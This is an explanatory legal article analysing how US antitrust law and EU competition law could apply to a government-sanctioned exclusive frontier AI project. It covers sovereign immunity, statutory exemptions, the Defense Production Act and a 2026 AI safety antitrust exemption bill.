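# Competition law challenges to a government-sanctioned frontier AI monopoly

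## The exclusive project and the competition laws that could reach it

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits how firms can avoid competition by restricting agreements between competitors, mergers, and the methods a dominant firm may use to keep newcomers out. But governments sometimes want a monopoly, and they have reserved postal delivery, telephone service and satellite links for single operators. Excluded firms have gone to court to enter those markets.

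Some writers have proposed a monopoly over the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, called frontier models. In an exclusive project, one or more governments would give a single enterprise the sole right, in law or in practice, to train those models. An excluded developer is a company that could build frontier models but is outside the project and is either banned from competing with it or seriously hindered from doing so. No exclusive project existed in December 2026. Whether an excluded developer could use competition law to challenge one depends heavily on who runs the project and which government excluded other developers.

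### Two published plans

The more detailed plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The plan defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. It is modelled on Intelsat, the treaty organisation through which the United States and its allies owned a global satellite system. Intelsat's first manager was Comsat, a private American company.

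Nine countries would found the new organisation: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Only countries would vote, in proportion to their equity, so the US could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, including which laboratory gets the development contract, would need a two-thirds majority and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

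The exclusivity comes from a promise by the members to ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty at the end of the plan is a little looser. It allows a training run of more than 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of the arithmetic that training takes) if the organisation approves it and can verify that the model is not learning to automate AI research. Under an outright ban, a developer could challenge only the law itself. Under an approval rule, it could also challenge a refusal, and the body that refused would be selling competing models. The texts also differ on investment, since the summary opens the shares to any company that accepts the rules, while the draft treaty invites only companies worth more than $1 trillion. Forethought presents all this as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

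In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a model in which one or more ordinary companies develop AGI under rules set by the host government, and investors around the world can buy their shares. In the single-company version, a listed American firm that Bostrom calls AGI Corp gets official help to build a big lead. Governments could give it subsidies and tax breaks, and pass rules that hold back its competitors, for example by restricting their access to advanced chips. AGI Corp could then buy those competitors, and the US government "could agree to waive antitrust enforcement". That promise would restrain the government's own enforcers but not private plaintiffs.

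In Bostrom's version, AGI Corp would have a monopoly in practice, created partly by public measures and partly by its own purchases, but nothing forbids a rival from training a frontier model. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, and the version with several omits the measures against competitors.

### Why one project, and why not

Forethought's main reason for exclusivity is that a developer with no close rival could slow down or pause while its systems were improving very quickly. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. A monopolist could also bring forward the less dangerous uses of AI and refuse the worst ones. It would also find it easier to stop thieves from copying the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model.

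The main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) judged one Western project probably worse than several for this reason, though with little confidence. Without competing projects, fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose misconduct. The project would also grow closer to the government, and at the extreme a small group could use it to seize permanent control. Forethought also doubted some of the claimed benefits, because regulation might temper the race between Western companies without merging their efforts, and one large project might attract more determined thieves.

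Part of the objection is economic. Competition gives firms a reason to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices, and Forethought expected a single project to give the public less access to advanced AI. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, adds in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that under public ownership officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, a choice that markets make by trial and error. Competition courts know how to weigh higher prices, lost access and slower innovation, but they have no doctrine for weighing even a serious danger of a coup.

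### Four designs

The project's legal form determines whom a developer could sue. Forms other than those in the two plans are possible, and four designs cover most of them.

A federal agency could train the models itself, with a statute or an order to keep everyone else out. A developer challenging that arrangement would be suing the United States. Ackerman (2026) supported the idea in October, calling for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Senator Bernie Sanders, as R Street Institute noted, argued for a 50% government stake in the large AI companies, which would not create this design because private companies would remain as possible defendants.

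A private consortium could run the project under a federal charter or contract. Examples would be AGI Corp, if the federal government formally adopted it, and a joint venture of several laboratories that train models for a government department. The developer would then be suing private companies, which would argue that they did only what the government wanted.

A treaty organisation could own the project, and national signatories could take part in its commercial work. A signatory is the body a state names for that purpose, and it is sometimes a private company, as Comsat was for the United States. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's meeting of signatories, in which each signatory's vote depended on how much it used the system. Only countries would sit on the board under Forethought's later plan, so a project with private signatories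 would be closer to Intelsat than that plan is. Possible defendants include the organisation, the signatories and the laboratory that holds the development contract.

Finally, a US state or a Member State of the European Union (EU) could favour a company or consortium of its own, either by granting it an exclusive right or by giving it land, cheap electricity and money that competitors do not get. A treaty could also lead a Member State to do this. For example, Germany and the Netherlands are founders in Forethought's plan, and each would need some national measure to stop frontier training on its own territory.

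A hypothetical developer excluded from the project illustrates the stakes. It has yearly revenue of $4 billion and a profit of $1 billion, and makes a fifth of its sales, or $800 million, in the EU. Although it is large by ordinary standards, the draft treaty would invite it to buy shares only if investors valued it at more than 250 times its yearly revenue.

### The American statutes

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 applies only to agreements between two or more parties. It would be the natural basis for a challenge if several laboratories agreed among themselves to join the project and stop training outside it. It would also be the natural basis if a chipmaker agreed to sell its most advanced chips only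 to the project, an arrangement that Forethought raises as a possibility.

Section 2 makes it an offence to monopolise any part of trade, or to attempt or conspire to do so, and a firm acting alone can break it. A firm may lawfully be large, but it breaks section 2 if it gains or keeps a monopoly by shutting out rivals rather than by selling a better product. Both sections carry civil and criminal penalties. The criminal penalties include fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and prison terms of up to ten years for an individual.

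Two other provisions affect the choice of design. The first defines the "persons" to whom the Act applies to include corporations existing under, or authorised by, federal, state or foreign law, so a federal charter does not take a consortium outside the Act. The definition does not mention the United States or its agencies, which favours a project run by a federal agency. Under the second provision, the Act covers foreign trade other than imports only where the conduct has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on commerce within the United States, on imports, or on the export business of someone in the United States. If a treaty organisation shut the hypothetical developer out of Japan, the developer would have an American claim for lost Japanese sales only if it exported from the US or could show an effect on the American market.

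Section 7 of the *Clayton Act* of 1914 prohibits a company from acquiring another's shares or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". AGI Corp's purchases of its competitors would clearly be covered. The section exempts deals that certain named authorities, such as the Secretary of Transportation and the Surface Transportation Board, approve under their statutory powers. Those authorities do not include the Department of Commerce or any AI regulator, so approval from either would not exempt a merger unless Congress changed the law.

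The Clayton Act also gives private parties remedies. Under section 4, anyone whose business or property is injured by an antitrust violation can recover treble damages (three times the loss), plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. The plaintiff has four years to sue. Section 16 provides for injunctions against threatened loss, so a developer can sue before the project harms it.

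### The European treaty articles

The European Union's competition rules are in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). They apply to "undertakings", meaning any entity that carries on an economic activity, whatever its legal form or funding. A public body that sells AI services can therefore be an undertaking.

Article 101 is the rough equivalent of section 1 of the Sherman Act. It prohibits agreements between undertakings that may affect trade between Member States and that have the object or effect of preventing, restricting or distorting competition. Its examples include agreements that limit "technical development, or investment", a description that fits a pact not to train large models fairly well. An agreement can still be lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, and imposes only indispensable restrictions.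 It must also not let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question, and an exclusive project would have trouble meeting that condition.

Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position in the EU's internal market or a substantial part of it. It is close to section 2 of the Sherman Act, except that it governs how a dominant firm behaves, not how the firm became dominant.

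Article 106 binds governments, and neither American statute has a similar clause. When a Member State grants an exclusive right, which reserves an activity to one undertaking, it may not enact or keep in force any measure contrary to the treaty, including the competition articles. This duty falls only on Member States, so a German ban on training outside the project could breach Article 106, but an American ban could not. There is an exception for services of general economic interest, which a public authority entrusts to an undertaking because the market would not supply them adequately. The undertaking must follow the competition rules only so far as they do not obstruct its task. A government would no doubt argue that the safe development of frontier AI is such a service.

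Article 107 covers state aid, which is a selective advantage that comes from a Member State's resources, distorts or threatens to distort competition, and affects trade between Member States. Such aid is incompatible with the internal market unless the treaty provides otherwise. Dutch or German funding for the project could therefore be state aid, but US Treasury funding could not.

### Who may bring a case

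An excluded developer can sue under sections 4 and 16 of the Clayton Act, and its customers and the project's customers may also have claims. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued those companies in a federal court in California in September. They allege that the companies' leaders agreed, largely through public statements on a single day, to slow the development of AI, and that the slowdown makes a paid subscription worth less. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Subscribers could make a similar complaint about an exclusive project that held back better models.

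Customers face obstacles that a developer may not. In October 2025 a group of ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, alleging that it had raised the price of ChatGPT by limiting OpenAI's access to computing power. They asked for treble damages and an injunction that could split off Microsoft's generative AI business (Mealey's, *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership*, 2025). Microsoft replied that the injury was indirect and speculative, and that any surviving claims belonged in arbitration (Miller, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*, 2026). The subscribers had bought from OpenAI, not Microsoft. A developer that loses the ability to train its own models can point to a more direct loss.

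State attorneys general can recover treble damages under section 4C of the *Clayton Act*, but only on behalf of natural persons who live in their state. The court must exclude any amount that belongs to a business, so an attorney general could recover money for households that overpaid for AI services but not for the hypothetical developer. Foreign governments can sue as injured buyers, but in most cases they can recover only their actual loss.

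Federal enforcers have wide powers but the least reason to use them here, because an administration that sponsors the project would be challenging its own policy. The Department of Justice can prosecute violations of the Sherman Act or seek injunctions against them, and it shares merger review with the Federal Trade Commission. The United States can also claim treble damages for injury to its own business or property, for instance if it overpays for AI services.

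In the EU, the European Commission and national authorities enforce the competition articles, and Article 106 lets the Commission address a decision to the Member State itself. Governments there would have less control over the enforcer, because no single Member State directs the Commission. The hypothetical developer could complain to the Commission or claim compensation in a national court, which would award its actual loss plus interest but would not triple it.

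## Checking whether Congress has put the project beyond antitrust law

Congress wrote the antitrust laws and can exempt anyone from them. Before drafting a complaint, a lawyer for the excluded developer would check whether the defendant is subject to those laws and, if so, whether a statute exempts its conduct. Antitrust law applies to private companies by default, but to federal agencies only if Congress has provided for it.

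### Suing the United States

The rule that protects federal agencies comes from *United States v. Cooper Corporation* (1941), a U.S. Supreme Court case that the government lost. The United States had sued tyre manufacturers for treble damages, alleging that they colluded on bids to supply it. At the time, the Sherman Act gave that remedy to "any person" injured by "any other person or corporation". The Court held that the word "person" does not ordinarily include the sovereign, and noted that the Act already gave the government separate remedies. Because the Act used the same word for plaintiffs and defendants, the government could not be sued as a "person" either. Congress later gave the United States a right to damages but did not change the definition of "person".

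The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries (USA) Ltd* (2004). Flamingo made mail sacks for the Postal Service until the Postal Service ended its contract. The company then sued, alleging that the Postal Service had tried to suppress competition and create a monopoly in mail sack production.

The Supreme Court said that a judge must first ask whether Congress has waived the government's immunity from suit and, if it has, whether the law that the plaintiff relies on applies to this defendant. Congress had waived the Postal Service's immunity by giving it the power "to sue and be sued in its official name". But the Sherman Act applies only to persons, and the Court held that the Postal Service is not a person under the Act because it is part of the government "in both form and function". Congress had made it an independent establishment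 of the executive branch, not a corporation. It also had to serve the whole country, did not seek profits, and had governmental powers such as the compulsory purchase of land. The Court rejected the lower court's view that the Postal Service was immune only for conduct that Congress had commanded.

Other federal businesses have the same protection. The Justice Department's brief for the Postal Service cited a 1981 appeals court decision that the federally owned Alaska Railroad was not a "person" under the antitrust laws. If a federal department trained the only frontier models, the hypothetical developer would have no antitrust claim against the department, even if it lost all of its $4 billion in yearly revenue. A law that allowed suits against the department would not help, because the antitrust laws would still not apply to it. The developer would have to consider claims against the department's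 private contractors, or claims under other laws.

### The postal exception

The case for treating a federal business like any other is that it can harm competitors in the same way. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a group that litigates for free enterprise, made this argument to the Court, according to WLF's *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries (U.S.A.) Ltd*. The foundation pointed out that the Postal Service had begun to compete with private firms outside its traditional mail delivery.

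Congress accepted part of the argument in the Postal Accountability and Enhancement Act of 2006. For products outside the legal monopoly on carrying letters, the Postal Service and any federal agency acting on its behalf or in concert with it now have no sovereign immunity and count as persons under the antitrust laws. A parcel company can therefore sue under antitrust law over how the Postal Service sells parcel delivery, but nobody can sue under it over the letter monopoly.

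The 2006 Act does not apply to a federal AI project, though Congress could write a similar provision for one. That provision would not address the developer's main complaint, because frontier training would be the protected monopoly, as letters are for the Postal Service. It would help the developer if the agency used its frontier models to take over a market that the law left open, for instance by selling a coding assistant below cost until its private competitors closed. A developer with good products based on smaller models would want to ask for such a clause before Congress passed the project's founding statute.

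### A chartered or part-owned company

A private company with a federal charter is an ordinary antitrust defendant, because the Sherman Act's definition of "person" includes federal corporations. It is less certain whether the definition covers a corporation that the government wholly owns. In *Flamingo* the Court observed that it would have had to ask this question if Congress had made the Postal Service a federal corporation. Congress had not, so the Court left the question open.

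Part ownership gives much less protection. In *Bank of the United States v. Planters' Bank of Georgia* (1824), the Supreme Court allowed a suit against a bank in which the state of Georgia held shares. Chief Justice Marshall wrote that a government that becomes a partner in a trading company gives up its sovereign character in that company's business. On that reasoning, the 50% stake in AI companies that Senator Sanders has argued for would not by itself make those companies immune.

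A company that the government controls may count as part of the government for some legal purposes but not others. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger rail company, was part of the government for First Amendment purposes because Congress had created it by special law to pursue public goals and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Amtrak's founding statute declared that it was not a federal agency. The Court held that this declaration could not remove constitutional rights but did settle matters within Congress's control, such as sovereign immunity. Whether antitrust law applies is also within Congress's control, so a charter declaring that the AI company is not an agency would be strong evidence that the developer can sue it under antitrust law, even if federal officials run its board.

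This gives the project's sponsors a reason to prefer an agency. But federal pay and procurement rules would apply to an agency unless Congress waived them, and private investors could not buy shares in it. Both plans described earlier rely on private laboratories and outside investment, so their participants would need a statute to protect them from antitrust law.

### Express exemptions

An express exemption is a statute that explicitly places certain conduct outside the antitrust laws. It is the safest protection for a private participant. For example, when the Surface Transportation Board approves a railway merger, the companies are exempt from the antitrust laws, and from other federal, state and local law, as far as necessary to carry out the merger. Similar wording would give an exclusive AI project almost all the protection it would need. But it would have to be drafted carefully,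 because courts read exemptions narrowly. A clause that protected only agreements between the participating laboratories might still allow claims for monopolisation under section 2 of the Sherman Act, or for buying up competitors under section 7 of the Clayton Act.

Congress can also pass an exemption while a case is under way. In 2002, medical residents brought an antitrust suit alleging that the national programme that matches new doctors with hospitals held down their pay. In 2004 Congress declared the matching programme lawful and barred its use as evidence in antitrust cases, including pending ones, and the court dismissed the core of the suit. Congress did not exempt agreements to fix the residents' pay. The excluded developer faces a similar risk, since a project important enough to justify a monopoly would have supporters in Congress.

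Exemptions can also expire. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in February 2026 Congress extended it only until the end of September. An exemption with an end date is a poor basis for a project that needs years of investment, because the participants could be sued for anything they did after it lapsed.

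### When regulation displaces antitrust law

If Congress sets up a regulator for frontier AI and does not mention antitrust law, the defendants will argue for implied repeal, meaning that the later regulatory statute displaces antitrust law because the two clearly conflict. Courts are reluctant to accept this argument. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone wires to two nonmember Texas dealers, without telling the dealers why. Federal law required the exchange to regulate itself, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had no power to review this kind of decision. The Supreme Court let the dealers sue, holding that antitrust law gives way only as far as necessary to make the regulatory statute work.

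The current test comes from *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007). Investors had sued leading investment banks over several hundred share offerings, mostly by technology companies. They alleged that the banks sold popular shares only to buyers who promised to pay high commissions, take less attractive shares as well, or buy more of the same shares later at rising prices. The Supreme Court considered four factors:

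- whether a regulator had legal authority to supervise the conduct
- whether the regulator had used that authority
- whether applying both bodies of law risked conflicting guidance, duties or standards
- whether the conduct lay squarely within the area that the regulatory law was meant to govern

All four favoured the banks. The SEC supervised share offerings closely, and offerings are central to the securities markets. The Court was most concerned about conflict. Only a fine line separated lawful from unlawful sales methods, and judges and juries around the country might draw it in different places, so banks would avoid methods that the SEC wanted to allow. The investors lost even though the SEC disapproved of the alleged conduct. Implied repeal can therefore protect conduct that the regulator has not approved.

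In December 2026, an exclusive project would have had a weak argument that Congress had put it beyond antitrust law, because no federal agency had general authority over who may train a frontier model. New legislation could change that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a law with testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside AI companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. If an agency enforced such limits, an antitrust judgment that punished companies for keeping to the same pace could easily conflict with the agency's work.

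A statute that gave one project the sole right to train frontier models would go further. A court could hardly order the project to admit competitors whom Congress had excluded. But implied repeal would protect only conduct that the regulator could supervise. If the agency decided who may train models but had no authority over chip sales, the developer could argue, as the Texas dealers did, that nobody was reviewing an exclusive contract between the project and a chipmaker.

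### Savings clauses

Congress can rule out implied repeal with a savings clause, which states that the new law leaves antitrust law in place. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 has a broad one, which says that nothing in the Act is to "modify, impair, or supersede" the application of the antitrust laws. The Supreme Court considered this clause in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), where a customer of a rival telephone company alleged that Verizon had given rivals poor access to its network. The Court remarked that the Act's detailed rules might otherwise have been a good candidate for implied repeal, but antitrust law still applied because of the savings clause.

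The customer still lost, and the Court held that the clause preserved antitrust claims that met existing standards but did not create new ones. Verizon's duty to share its network came from the 1996 Act, and breaking that duty was not in itself an antitrust violation. Likewise, if a frontier AI statute required the project to license its models to outsiders, a savings clause would not turn every breach of the licensing rules into an antitrust claim for treble damages.

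The developer should still want the clause, since without it a court might never consider the merits. Congress included a comparable provision in the Communications Satellite Act, which authorized the creation of Comsat, so it can protect competition while creating a privileged national company.

### Emergency agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest in existing law to protecting an AI consortium from antitrust liability. It lets competitors cooperate for national defence under government supervision and gives them a defence to antitrust claims, but the procedure is demanding.

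The President must first find that existing conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. The President, or a Senate-confirmed official with delegated authority, may then consult companies about a voluntary agreement. Such an official must consult the Attorney General and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and get the Attorney General's approval, before consulting companies.

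A federal official chairs the meetings at which the companies work out the agreement. The government announces the meetings in advance and opens them to interested people unless there is a legal reason, such as secrecy, to close them. The Attorney General and the FTC receive a full transcript. These rules would be a problem for sponsors who wanted to plan an AI project in private, although classified discussions could be closed.

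Once the companies have a draft agreement, the responsible official must certify in writing that it is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC, must also find that its purpose could not reasonably be achieved through a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement. The government publishes this finding. An agreement lasts up to five years, and renewing it requires a new certification and a new finding.

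A participant who follows the rules has a defence to civil and criminal antitrust actions, including actions under similar state laws. But the participant must prove that its conduct was within the scope of the agreement, which the government must have authorised and actively supervised. The defence fails if the plaintiff shows that the participant acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws.

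The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even in that undisputed emergency, its agreement on making and distributing critical medical supplies took effect in August 2020, about three months after FEMA held a public meeting in May. Companies could then join more specific plans of action, for example on protective equipment.

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, but the expiry clause exempts section 708. That section was therefore available in December 2026 whether or not the rest had lapsed. The Act's definition of "national defense" is not exempt, so its lapse could lead to a dispute over the scope of section 708.

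Section 708 fits an exclusive project imperfectly. FEMA wanted companies to produce more and share what they had, whereas an exclusive project would stop most of them from producing frontier models at all. The agreement must also be voluntary, so section 708 does not let the participants impose a ban on a developer that refuses to sign. The participants could still agree to stop their own separate training and pool their work, and the Attorney General could find that only a single project would be safe enough. An excluded developer would have trouble overturning that finding, even though it came from an official of the administration that wanted the project. The developer would have a better chance challenging conduct that the agreement does not cover. For example, if the text covered joint training but did not mention chips, section 708 would not protect a joint refusal to let outsiders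 buy chips.

### Research joint ventures

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives less protection but is easier to use. Congress passed it in 1984 for joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead suggested existing laws on collaborative research as one model for protecting joint safety work by AI laboratories.

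The Act has two main benefits for a joint venture. First, courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason, weighing its benefits and harms to competition, rather than condemn it as illegal per se without examining its justification. Second, if the participants notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, plus interest and costs, for conduct that the notice covers. If the hypothetical developer proved that a notified venture had unlawfully cost it one year's profit, it would recover $1 billion plus interest instead of $3 billion.

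The Act gives no immunity, so the developer can still win damages and seek an injunction, which might matter more to it than money. The Act's definition of a joint venture also leaves out some conduct that would make a project exclusive. It generally excludes agreements that restrict the participants' other research, unless the restriction is reasonably needed to protect secrets they have contributed. A promise by each laboratory to train no frontier models outside the project would usually be a restriction on other research. The participants could argue that the promise stops staff from carrying shared secrets back to a private project, but a complete ban on outside training would be hard to justify on that ground.

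Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* doubts that the Act's notification process suits AI safety work, because researchers who find a dangerous flaw often need to talk immediately and have no formal contract to notify. An exclusive project would not have this problem, since it would certainly have written contracts. It would probably file the notice to reduce the damages it could face, and seek protection for its exclusivity outside the Act.

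### The exemption that AI companies sought in 2026

In 2026 the leading American AI companies asked for an antitrust exemption so they could coordinate on safety while remaining separate competitors. Nobody proposed the exemption as a way to create a single project, but the dispute over it is the best recent evidence of how Congress and federal enforcers would respond if such a project asked for one.

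In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The sponsors presented it mainly as a defence against China. Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) emphasises espionage and distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. The bill also covers help with biological and other weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down.

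Under the bill, companies could exchange information about these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. They would not need its approval. In a lawsuit, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. Under the bill's definition of that phrase, only an insubstantial part of the conduct could have another purpose. Private parties could still sue over anything outside the exemption. The Attorney General could seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove their defence, or if their conduct was likely to increase the covered risks overall.

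Parts of the bill could help an exclusive project. The bill denies protection to market allocation, monopolisation and boycotts in its provision on exchanging information and assistance, but not in its provision on agreements to restrict training. Several laboratories could therefore notify an agreement to end their separate training, and argue that it was lawful even though it left one supplier. The notice would be confidential, so an excluded developer might not know what they had agreed. The laboratories' main obstacle would be the requirement of an exclusive purpose, because a project that sold the only frontier models would make a great deal of money from the arrangement and would have to persuade a court that the money was incidental.

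A similar proposal in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* was more cautious. It would have protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate delays, whereas the Senate bill also names the agreements themselves.

The public argument began in September, when Amodei called for slower AI development. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted a narrow waiver so that competitors could hold safety conversations, which governments would have to permit but need not join. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with the call to slow down. Two days later, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The subscribers who sued four AI companies that month have used this sequence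 of statements against the companies.

The case for an exemption is that existing law discourages useful cooperation and may prohibit it. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that a joint pause looks like an agreement between competitors to limit output, which courts usually treat as illegal per se. The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments and checks on compliance, also help prove that an agreement existed. Safety may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court called this a frontal assault on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies because the dangers are catastrophic, but that few company lawyers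 would want to test this through years of litigation.

A Just Security article adds evidence that fear of antitrust claims has already had an effect. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The testimony comes from an interested party, and companies also have commercial reasons to keep information from each other. The article's authors had worked on the proposal through the Law Reform Institute and advised the sponsors' offices.

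Opponents suspect the companies' motives. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that the regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let the established companies cooperate. He was giving a personal opinion and noted that President Trump would set federal AI policy. The administration also criticized the request, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which reports that the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of concentrated corporate power, called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

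Other opponents think that an exemption is unnecessary. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing legal routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about an exemption in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most rejected a statutory exemption, though many wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber did not name the experts it quoted, so their answers are better read as a range of informed views than as a measure of professional opinion.

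The opponents have the better argument on sharing information, much of which is probably lawful already. They are less convincing on a binding pause, for the reasons Felstead gives. Neither camp's arguments offer much support for an exclusive project. Ferguson's objection to entry barriers applies more strongly to a project that excludes everyone else, and even the bill's supporters defended it as narrow. To get an exemption from Congress, such a project would need either a different Congress or much more frightening facts.

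No AI antitrust exemption was law in early December 2026. The American Institute of Physics, in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists nothing for the Senate bill after its introduction on 23 July. The institute also lists nothing further for the House version introduced the same day. Supporters had also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill at one point earlier in the year.

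### A promise not to enforce

An administration that cannot get an exemption through Congress might promise not to sue, as in Bostrom's model. The Justice Department and the FTC can choose their cases, and they can formally state their intentions in advance through business review letters and advisory opinions. These would reduce the project's risk of criminal prosecution and of a federal suit to break it up.

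The Justice Department and the FTC can waive only their own claims. The private right to sue under the Clayton Act does not depend on federal permission, and only Congress can take it away. In 2014, for example, the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Just Security recounts that companies remained uncertain, partly because the statement did not protect them from private plaintiffs or state-law claims, and Congress passed an antitrust exemption for such sharing the following year.

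As Felstead points out, state attorneys general are also free to disagree with the federal government. Most states have their own antitrust statutes. In 2019 a group of states sued to stop T-Mobile from buying its competitor Sprint. They went to trial even after the Justice Department had settled with the companies and the federal telecommunications regulator had approved the deal. The judge heard the states' evidence on competition before ruling against them in 2020. He gave the federal agencies' views some weight but did not treat them as binding.

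An administration's promise not to sue may not last as long as the legal risk. A new president can appoint enforcers who disagree with the previous ones. If an administration made the promise in its final year, its successor could sue over a project that was still shutting out competitors. The excluded developer could have sued from the beginning.

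## Testing whether the government ordered the exclusion or only approved it

If Congress passes no exemption, private laboratories could still run the exclusive project as a consortium under a federal contract. When the excluded developer sues, the laboratories will reply that the government told them to keep it out. American courts accept this defence under conduct-based immunity, which protects a private firm from antitrust liability for particular acts that the federal government ordered, but not for anything else the firm does.

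Officials often do not order the exclusion. They may only have known about it, or have signed a contract that the laboratories drafted. This is a difficulty for the consortium because the laboratories' defence is weaker the more they decided for themselves.

### Officials who knew and did not object

In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a scheme by the major oil companies to raise petrol prices in the Midwest. Independent refiners in East Texas and nearby fields had surplus petrol that was pushing prices down. The major companies agreed to buy the surplus, each taking responsibility for particular refiners. Their contracts with wholesalers were tied to the market price, so the purchases made petrol more expensive for wholesalers and drivers.

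When the federal government prosecuted the companies, they wanted to show the jury that the Federal Petroleum Administration had encouraged and acquiesced in the buying, but the trial judge excluded the evidence. An appeals court overturned the convictions, but the Supreme Court restored them and approved the judge's ruling. Price-fixing agreements are illegal per se, so the companies' reasons did not matter, and only Congress could exempt the oil industry. The Court added that officials' tacit approval of the buying could not have given the companies immunity, because Congress had set out a procedure for that in its 1933 industrial recovery law and the companies had not followed it.

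A president's public praise does not give an AI consortium an antitrust defence, nor does an adviser's private urging that two laboratories merge their training. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act now provides a formal procedure for obtaining antitrust immunity, with published findings and supervised meetings. A court would probably ask why laboratories that wanted immunity had not used it.

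### Officials who signed the contract

The Otter Tail Power Company sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas, under local franchises of 10 to 20 years. When the franchises ran out in Elbow Lake, Minnesota, and Hankinson, North Dakota, residents voted to set up municipal systems. The federal Bureau of Reclamation was willing to sell them power, but the only available lines belonged to Otter Tail. The company refused to carry the power, citing contracts with the Bureau and other suppliers that barred the use of its lines for towns where it had been the retailer. Elbow Lake built its own generating plant, and Hankinson gave up and renewed the franchise.

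The government sued, and in *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled four to three against the company. The contract terms divided up territory, which is illegal per se, and the Bureau of Reclamation's signature did not make them lawful. Contracting officers cannot grant immunity from the Sherman Act, and a restrictive clause in a federal contract is valid only if the agency's governing statutes allow it. Otter Tail also argued that federal power regulation displaced antitrust law, but the Court was reluctant to accept this where companies acted on "business judgment and not regulatory coercion".

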